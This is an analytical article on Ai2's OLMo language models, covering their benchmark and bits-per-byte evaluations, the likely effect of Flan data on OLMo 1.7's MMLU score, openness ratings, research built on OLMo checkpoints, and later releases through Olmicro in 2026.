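Benchmarks test a base model on something it was never trained to do. Paloma, Ai2's other test, measures the thing it was trained to do, which is to predict text. The measure is bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gives the whole text) ÷ (length of the text in bytes)

A lower number is better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes models comparable even when their tokenizers cut the text differently.

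Groeneveld and colleagues combined 11 of Paloma's 18 sources of text, leaving out sources that aren't public, text from fringe or toxic forums, and code. On this combination, OLMo performed about as well as its rivals. According to the launch post, OLMo and the Llama models predicted the text about equally well when trained on the same number of tokens.

Ai2 removed documents that overlapped with the Paloma test from OLMo's training data, but the other developers had not done this for their models. Llama 2 may have been trained on some of the test text, which would make it better at predicting that text, so the comparison could understate OLMo's relative performance.

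However, Ai2 created both the test and OLMo's training set, and models do best on text that resembles what they trained on. OLMo, trained mostly on Common Crawl, beat every other model on C4, which consists of filtered Common Crawl pages. It learned more slowly than the others on Wikipedia and scientific papers. Falcon did best on its own web data, and Pythia did best on the Pile, which it was trained on, even though it saw only about an eighth as many tokens as OLMo.

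MPT improved faster than the other models on the combined test. Groeneveld and colleagues suggest that its data mix may be one reason, since 27 percent of it came from outside Common Crawl, compared with 18 percent for LLaMA and 11 percent for OLMo. If that is right, OLMo's heavy reliance on web text hurt its performance on the kinds of text that are hardest to find more of.

OLMo was also far ahead on a collection of 100 programming languages. That result deserves less weight, because Paloma's method for removing overlaps between training and test data doesn't work on code, and Ai2 had prepared the test code the same way as OLMo's training code.

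### The chat models

Ai2 tuned OLMo 7B in two steps: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Tülu 2, its own collection of example conversations, and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Since Ai2 had already put Llama 2 through the same two steps, the comparison comes close to isolating the base model:

| Test | OLMo 7B + SFT + DPO | Llama 2 7B + SFT + DPO |
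|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.2 | 50.7 |
| AlpacaEval, percent of answers preferred | 69.3 | 85.1 |
| ToxiGen, percent of answers toxic (lower is better) | 1.7 | 0.5 |

AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 rates a model's answers to 805 requests above those of an older OpenAI model. The 16-point gap on this test is the largest of the three.

Groeneveld and colleagues offer two explanations. Llama 2 may have seen test questions during pretraining, and Ai2 had designed the Tülu mixture mainly for Llama models. Exposure to test questions could explain the MMLU result, but it's hard to see how it would help with AlpacaEval, which has no fixed right answers to memorize. The mixture could affect all three results. Ai2 adjusted some settings for OLMo, according to the launch post, but it doesn't seem to have built a new mixture around OLMo's weaknesses. A simpler explanation is that Llama 2 was the better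 base model. Its 4.5-point lead on MMLU after tuning is close to the 3.9 points that separated the two base models when they were tested without the lettered format.

DPO raised OLMo's AlpacaEval score from 57.0 to 69.3, cut toxic answers from 14.4 percent to 1.7 percent, and raised the share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA from 41.2 percent to 52.0 percent. But its GSM8K score fell from 15.5 to 11.0, undoing more than half of the improvement from SFT. Its score on TydiQA, which has questions in several languages, dropped from 35.2 to 21.7, well below the untuned model's 32.3, and its MMLU score fell by about a point. Ai2 also released the SFT version, which is a better starting point than the DPO version for arithmetic or for languages other than English.

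### Counting tokens, and the missing Mistral

In the launch post on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert argued that models in 2024 should be judged by how much ability they gained per token of training. On that view, OLMo was the best 7B base model available for download or one of the best. There is a good case for using this measure to judge whether Ai2's recipe works. More training text nearly always helps, so a model that gets the same result with less text probably has better data or a better design.

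But the argument doesn't help OLMo against Llama 2. Lambert wrote that OLMo "edges out" Llama 2 by training on about 20 percent more tokens, which would make OLMo less efficient per token, or at best no better. After the rescoring, OLMo scored slightly lower than Llama 2 despite training on more text.

The argument mattered more in the decision to leave Mistral 7B out of the comparison. Mistral had released that model in September 2023, but it appears in none of the paper's tables. Lambert's reason was a rumor that Mistral had trained it on two to four times as many tokens as Llama 2. Mistral hadn't disclosed the number, so a comparison per token was impossible, but the finished models could still be compared, and somebody choosing a model to download in February 2024 needed that comparison. When Gu and colleagues included Mistral 7B four months later, it averaged 79.1 on their ten tasks,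 nearly 14 points above OLMo 7B and 10 above Llama 2. Llama 2 was a reasonable baseline, but it was no longer the best open-weight model of its size.

### OLMo 1.7-7B

On 17 April 2024 Ai2 released OLMo 1.7-7B, which scored 52 on MMLU, 24 points above OLMo 7B and seven above Llama 2 7B. On GSM8K it scored 29, while the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 25. It had trained on 2.05 trillion tokens, fewer than OLMo 7B had, so this time Ai2 does better by Lambert's measure.

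Most of the changes were to the data:

- **Sources.** About a tenth of the new mixture was material that Ai2 chose for specialized knowledge and reasoning, including scientific papers, mathematical web pages and Flan, a large collection of tasks written out as instructions with answers.
- **Near-duplicates.** Ai2 gave each paragraph a score, the fraction of its 13-token sequences that recurred elsewhere in the web data. It deleted documents whose average score, weighted by length, was above 0.3, and then any remaining paragraph above 0.8. This removed 48 percent of the tokens in its main Common Crawl portion.
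- **Quality.** A small classifier, trained to tell sources such as Wikipedia and books from random web pages, fake news and adult sites, filtered the documents.

Ai2 also doubled the amount of text the model could process at once, to 4,096 tokens, and split training into two stages. The first stage ran for 2 trillion tokens and stopped while the learning rate was still high. In the second, the rate fell to zero over 50 billion tokens from a smaller mixture, which included all the available Wikipedia, mathematics and Flan data but left out the main Common Crawl portion. According to Ai2, the model already beat OLMo 7B after the first stage, and the second added two or three points.

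OLMo 1.7-7B scored 24 points higher than OLMo 7B on MMLU, but its improvement was narrow. On the eight core tasks it averages 70.4, about one point above OLMo 7B and level with Llama 2. Its BoolQ score rose by ten points, but its ARC-Challenge score fell by six. When Gu and colleagues tested the models on MMLU by ranking the text of the answers instead of their letters, it scored 42.4, only two points above OLMo 7B and still below Llama 2. Most of the 24-point gain therefore seems to have come from learning to handle lettered options. OLMo 1.7-7B began to do this after about 400 billion tokens of training, while OLMo 7B never did in 2.46 trillion, so the cause must be the content of the training data rather than the amount.

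Flan is the most likely explanation. Its makers excluded MMLU, but *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) reports that its step-by-step reasoning portion includes the training questions of GSM8K. The same portion includes ECQA, a set of worked explanations for another benchmark, CommonsenseQA. OLMo 1.7-7B scored 85.8 on CommonsenseQA, above the 83.2 of Llama 3 70B, a model ten times its size that scored far higher on nearly every other benchmark.

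Practice of this kind can raise a score substantially without any leaked test questions. In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023), a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 26.5 to 43.1 on MMLU after training on the benchmark's official training set, while its ARC-Easy score fell from 69.6 to 58.9. That training set is mainly reading comprehension, according to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), so the model probably learned more about how to take the test than about the facts it covers. The same paper recommends giving every model some practice on a task before comparing them.

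OLMo 1.7-7B's MMLU score of 52 is still legitimate. Being able to answer multiple-choice questions is useful, and Llama 2 may have had similar practice in training data that Meta has never released. Flan's effect on OLMo 1.7-7B's score can be partly tested. Someone could take the checkpoint from the end of the first training stage and repeat the last 50 billion tokens without Flan, using about a fortieth of the compute of the whole run. This would measure only the effect of Flan in the second stage, since the first-stage data also included it.

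## How researchers received OLMo and what they used it for

OLMo 7B's benchmark scores were little reason to choose it over Mistral 7B. Those who praised it in 2024 did so for its openness, and several had some connection with the project.

### Praise at the launch

Ai2's press release, which AIwire reproduced, included two endorsements. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a founding member of Ai2's scientific advisory board, was enthusiastic about getting OLMo to researchers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, credited open foundation models in general with "driving a burst of innovation" but didn't mention OLMo. Meta was one of the companies Ai2 criticized for not disclosing their training data.

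VentureBeat collected two more reactions. Jonathan Frankle, chief scientist at MosaicML and its owner Databricks, called the release "a giant leap for open science", though Databricks was a partner in the project and MosaicML had supplied the NVIDIA chips. Hugging Face's chief technology officer wrote that OLMo was "pushing the envelope of open source AI". Hugging Face hosts Ai2's models, as it does those of nearly every other developer.

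News coverage added little scrutiny. GeekWire repeated Ai2's claim that no other open model of this scale came with its data and training code. Axios' *Allen Institute for AI releases fully open-source large language model* (2024) did mention the wider dispute between people who wanted open models to prevent a concentration of power and people who feared such models would be hard to regulate.

In the launch post on Interconnects, Lambert embedded a tweet by Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia, and remarked on how few organizations had released everything. Biderman would have been a good outside judge of OLMo, but the post doesn't include her opinion of it.

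### Openness ratings and an award

Outsiders examined the release more carefully that spring, partly because the European Union's AI Act excuses some open-source models from documentation duties, so a company can gain legally from calling its model open. In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), two language scientists at Radboud University, rated 40 text generators whose makers called them open. They scored each model on 14 features, including the training data, code, documentation and license, giving one point for each open feature and half a point for each partly open one.

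According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *How Open Are Open Models?*, the tuned version of OLMo 7B ranked first for openness. It scored 12.5 points out of 14, with 12 features open and one partly open. It lost a full point because it had no peer-reviewed paper. Llama 2's chat model had no fully open features.

*Not all 'open source' AI models are actually open* (Gibney, 2024), a news story in *Nature*, placed BLOOMZ, a tuned version of BLOOM, above OLMo. Its table showed only five features. BLOOMZ was fully open on all of them, while OLMo got half a point for its API, the interface through which programs can query a model. The two results are compatible, but they show how much a ranking near the top depends on the choice of features. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse weighted all 14 features equally, so a data sheet counts for as much as the training data. That weighting is poor for someone who wants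 to trace a model's behavior to its data, and the two researchers accept that other purposes may call for other weights.

In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, was drafting a definition of open-source AI that a system would either pass or fail. It asked volunteers to test the drafts on 13 systems. The Initiative reported that OLMo passed, along with Pythia, Google's T5 and LLM360's two models. BLOOM would have passed with a different license. Llama 2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required parts.

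OLMo's pass means less than it seems to. Two Google employees, Amanda Casari and Abdoulaye Diack, reviewed it without help from Ai2. In notes posted under the Open Source Initiative's *Initial Report on Definition Validation*, Casari wrote that Ai2's blog posts and code repositories were mostly up to date and easy to connect. But she and Diack found no single place that listed every component with its license, and they did not feel able to judge whether the licenses for anything other than software met the standard. Most of the volunteers who reviewed the other systems couldn't finish either. A graduate student would probably also have trouble establishing what they were allowed to do with OLMo, since two specialists in open source did.

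The definition also requires less than Ai2 released. A developer must publish enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system", but not the data itself. One participant in the discussion thought the definition would be stronger with examples of people rebuilding a model from its open parts, but nobody in the thread offered one in mid-2024.

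Ai2's researchers presented a peer-reviewed paper on OLMo in August 2024 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Bangkok. The ACL lists it as the winner of a Best Theme Paper Award. The theme was open science, open data and open models for reproducible research, so the judges were rewarding what Ai2 had released more than how well the model performed. The Dolma paper won a Best Resource Paper award at the same meeting, according to the Allen School's *A way with words and trillions of tokens* (2024).

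### Three studies that used the release

The title of Ai2's paper claims that OLMo accelerates the science of language models. Other people's research can test that claim in a way that awards and ratings can't. On launch day Lambert argued that a result about OLMo would last, whereas a result about ChatGPT holds only until OpenAI changes the model. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse describe the same problem from experience, noting that many research teams had built work on davinci models that OpenAI then withdrew. But Llama 2 has the same advantage as OLMo here, because anyone can keep a copy of it. To support the title's claim, a study has to use something that an open-weight release leaves out, and preferably something that Pythia could not have provided.

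#### How a model learns and forgets a fact

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), mostly at the South Korean university KAIST, posted their results in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* less than five months after OLMo's launch. They wrote 120 passages about invented people, places and events, so that the facts could not already be in the model's training data. They then resumed training on Dolma from early, middle and late OLMo checkpoints (roughly 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens), replacing some of the original text with the passages. Some passages appeared once, while others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, repeated either word for word or in paraphrase. At each step the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the correct ending of sentences that tested the facts. Some of these sentences repeated the passage,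 some reworded it, and some required combining several facts from it.

Each time a passage appeared in training, the model assigned a higher probability to the facts in it, but the gain faded as training continued on other text. Forgetting followed a power law, fast at first and then slower. Facts from passages repeated word for word faded faster than facts from paraphrases, which supports removing duplicates from training data. The model also forgot faster when the researchers trained it with much smaller batches. Late checkpoints were no better than early ones at learning a new fact, although the 7-billion-parameter model was better than OLMo 1B.

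These results suggest that models are bad at rare facts because they lose what they gain from each appearance of a fact before it appears again, so the gains never accumulate. This explanation extrapolates from short experiments with invented facts, whereas real facts appear in far more varied contexts.

An open-weight model such as Llama 2 would not have been enough for this work. Researchers could insert the same passages, but they would have to continue training on different text from Meta's, and that change might cause some of the forgetting. They would also have no early checkpoints. Pythia has both the data and the checkpoints, so it could have supported the work on forgetting and duplicates, but its whole run lasted 300 billion tokens, a fifth of the way to the latest checkpoint used here. That is too short to compare early and late training over the same range. LLM360's Amber, trained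 on 1.3 trillion tokens, would have covered most of that range.

#### How often a model must see a fact

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) depended even more on OLMo's training data. A language model represents "France" as a list of numbers. For some relations, such as a country and its capital, the same multiplication and addition turns any country's numbers into numbers that lead to its capital. Researchers call these relations linear. Many methods for reading or editing a model's knowledge assume that relations are linear, and nobody knew why only some are.

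The researchers counted how often the two halves of each fact, such as France and Paris, appeared together in the training text up to a given checkpoint. They compared these counts with how well a linear rule worked at that checkpoint. In OLMo 7B, a linear representation consistently formed once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 4,000 for OLMo 1B and about 2,000 for GPT-J, an older EleutherAI model with 6 billion parameters. When the pairs appeared during training didn't seem to matter. Some relations became linear below the threshold, so frequency doesn't fully explain the result. The study is also correlational, since the researchers didn't remove the pairs and train again.

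The researchers could not have made these counts for a model released without its training data. They could have used Pythia instead of OLMo for much of the work, but EleutherAI trained both Pythia and GPT-J on the same public dataset, the Pile. OLMo gave them a second dataset. They trained a statistical model that used the quality of a linear rule to estimate how often a term had appeared in a language model's training text, and it still worked reasonably well on a language model trained on different data. This method might reveal something about the training data of closed models, and testing it properly requires at least two models with different, known training data.

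The study is weaker evidence that people outside the project found the release useful. Its four researchers include Smith, who led the OLMo project, and Yanai Elazar, who co-wrote the OLMo paper.

#### When more pretraining makes a model worse

The third study has the most practical consequences. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that training a base model for longer can make it worse after fine-tuning, contrary to what developers usually assume. They gave different checkpoints of OLMo 1B the same instruction tuning. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was a better base model than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but after tuning it scored more than 2 percent worse on several standard benchmarks.

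The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon and other American universities, think that long training makes the weights more sensitive, so that any later change disturbs more of what the model has learned. The OLMo result alone can't establish this, because the learning rate was still falling between the two checkpoints, so they differ in more than the number of tokens. So the researchers trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and let the learning rate fall to zero in each. Longer training made these models more fragile too, even when the change to the weights was only random noise. It is less clear how many training tokens would harm a model of the size people use as an assistant.

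This study needed a series of checkpoints from one long run, which ordinary open-weight releases don't include. It did not need the training data, so a company afraid of lawsuits over its data could still make this kind of research possible by publishing its checkpoints. Pythia would have been a poor substitute because its 1-billion-parameter model saw a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 1B. Its smallest models saw more tokens per parameter, but they are so weak that developers could have learned little about their own models from a decline after tuning.

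All three studies used more than OLMo's weights, and two of them needed a training run longer than Pythia's. The length of OLMo's run mattered more than its rank against Llama 2, since none of these findings depends on whether the model scores 69 or 70 on eight benchmarks. It is harder to establish whether OLMo made science move faster, because some of this work would probably have gone ahead on Amber or Pythia, with a narrower range. The studies fit the uses that Ai2 now claims for its models. In *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*, Heineman (2026) lists five, including tracing behavior to pretraining data, understanding fine-tuning, and studying how models acquire and forget knowledge.

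### From OLMo 2 to the "model flow"

Ai2 gave researchers newer models in November 2024, when it released OLMo 2 in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters, trained on up to 5 trillion tokens. It again published the data, code and checkpoints. The Letter Two's *Ai2 Unveils OLMo 2* (2024) reported that Ai2 considered OLMo 2 comparable to Meta's Llama 3.1.

Ai2 released Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025, in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In *Olmo 3*, Ai2 said it was releasing the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency needed to create or change the model. It had already released much the same for pretraining in 2024. The larger change was in the training after that, since Olmo 3 includes models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and Ai2 published the data and the reinforcement learning behind them. That December, Artificial Analysis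 (2025), a company that tests AI models, gave the OLMo family 89 on its new openness index, the highest score. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 67.

Other developers have since caught up on openness. In August 2026 the European Open Source AI Index, which Dingemanse contributes to, listed Olmo 3 fourth, after the Chinese model YuLan-Mini, the Swiss model Apertus and BLOOMZ. The list appears to be ordered by openness.

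Olmo 3 also provided the example that the participant in the Open Source Initiative's discussion had wanted. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) pretrained Olmo 3 7B again from scratch, using Google's chips and training software. The copy's prediction error fell in the same way as the original's, and the two models performed alike on text and tasks held out from training. Ai2 staff took part, so this doesn't show that outsiders could have done it from the files alone, but it is a much better test of a recipe than Ai2's own two runs of OLMo 7B in 2024.

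Studies that trace a model's behavior to its training data have also moved to newer releases. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes work by Glenn Matlin and colleagues, who found that dialogue-heavy writing had an outsized influence on a model's ability to reason about people. In September 2026, Ai2 reported that the interpretability company Goodfire had used Ai2's open post-training data to trace unwanted behavior to individual training examples and to test fixes. Such fixes are close to what Hajishirzi had promised in 2024.

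### The team breaks up

By then most of the people who had led OLMo had left Ai2. Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive, resigned in March 2026. Bill Hilf, the board's chair, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Later that month, GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported that Farhadi and Hajishirzi were joining Microsoft's Superintelligence team while keeping their posts at the University of Washington. In May, GeekWire counted at least 10 former Ai2 staff at Microsoft, including Groeneveld, Luca Soldaini and Kyle Lo, who all co-wrote the OLMo paper. Smith stayed at Ai2 to lead a five-year, $152 million project, funded by the National Science Foundation and Nvidia, to build open models for science.

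Funding seems to have been part of the reason. Ai2's main funder, a foundation created under Paul Allen's instructions, was replacing its general annual grant with funding for individual proposals. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that the foundation was expected to favor practical applications over building open models. The foundation said that it was still developing its plans and that Ai2's mission hadn't changed.

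Lambert left Ai2 at the start of June. In *Farewell Ai2*, published on Interconnects, Lambert wrote that graduate students at a leading university had said they were building on Olmo, but that fully open post-training recipes were "about as far behind as they ever have been". In October Ai2 announced that it was pretraining the next Olmo, although the departure of so many of the builders had given reason to doubt that it would keep training large models from scratch.

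On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. They share one training recipe and come with 1,707 checkpoints. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents them as a successor to Pythia, which it calls one of the most widely used suites of its kind. Ai2 considers Pythia out of date because its largest model scores around chance on MMLU and can process only 2,048 tokens at once. Both criticisms apply almost equally to OLMo 7B, which has the same token limit and scored 28.3 on MMLU.

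Researchers can also use Olmicro to study how benchmark scores change with model size, which they could not do with the 2024 release. Pythia's models differ in size but share their training data, so researchers can see what size alone changes. But Ai2 trained OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B on different amounts of text, and two models would have been too few to show a trend. A line fitted to Olmicro's four smaller models predicts the largest one's average benchmark score to within 0.3 points. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on a single machine with eight current NVIDIA GPUs, so a university group could repeat the entire run with different data instead of resuming one of Ai2's.
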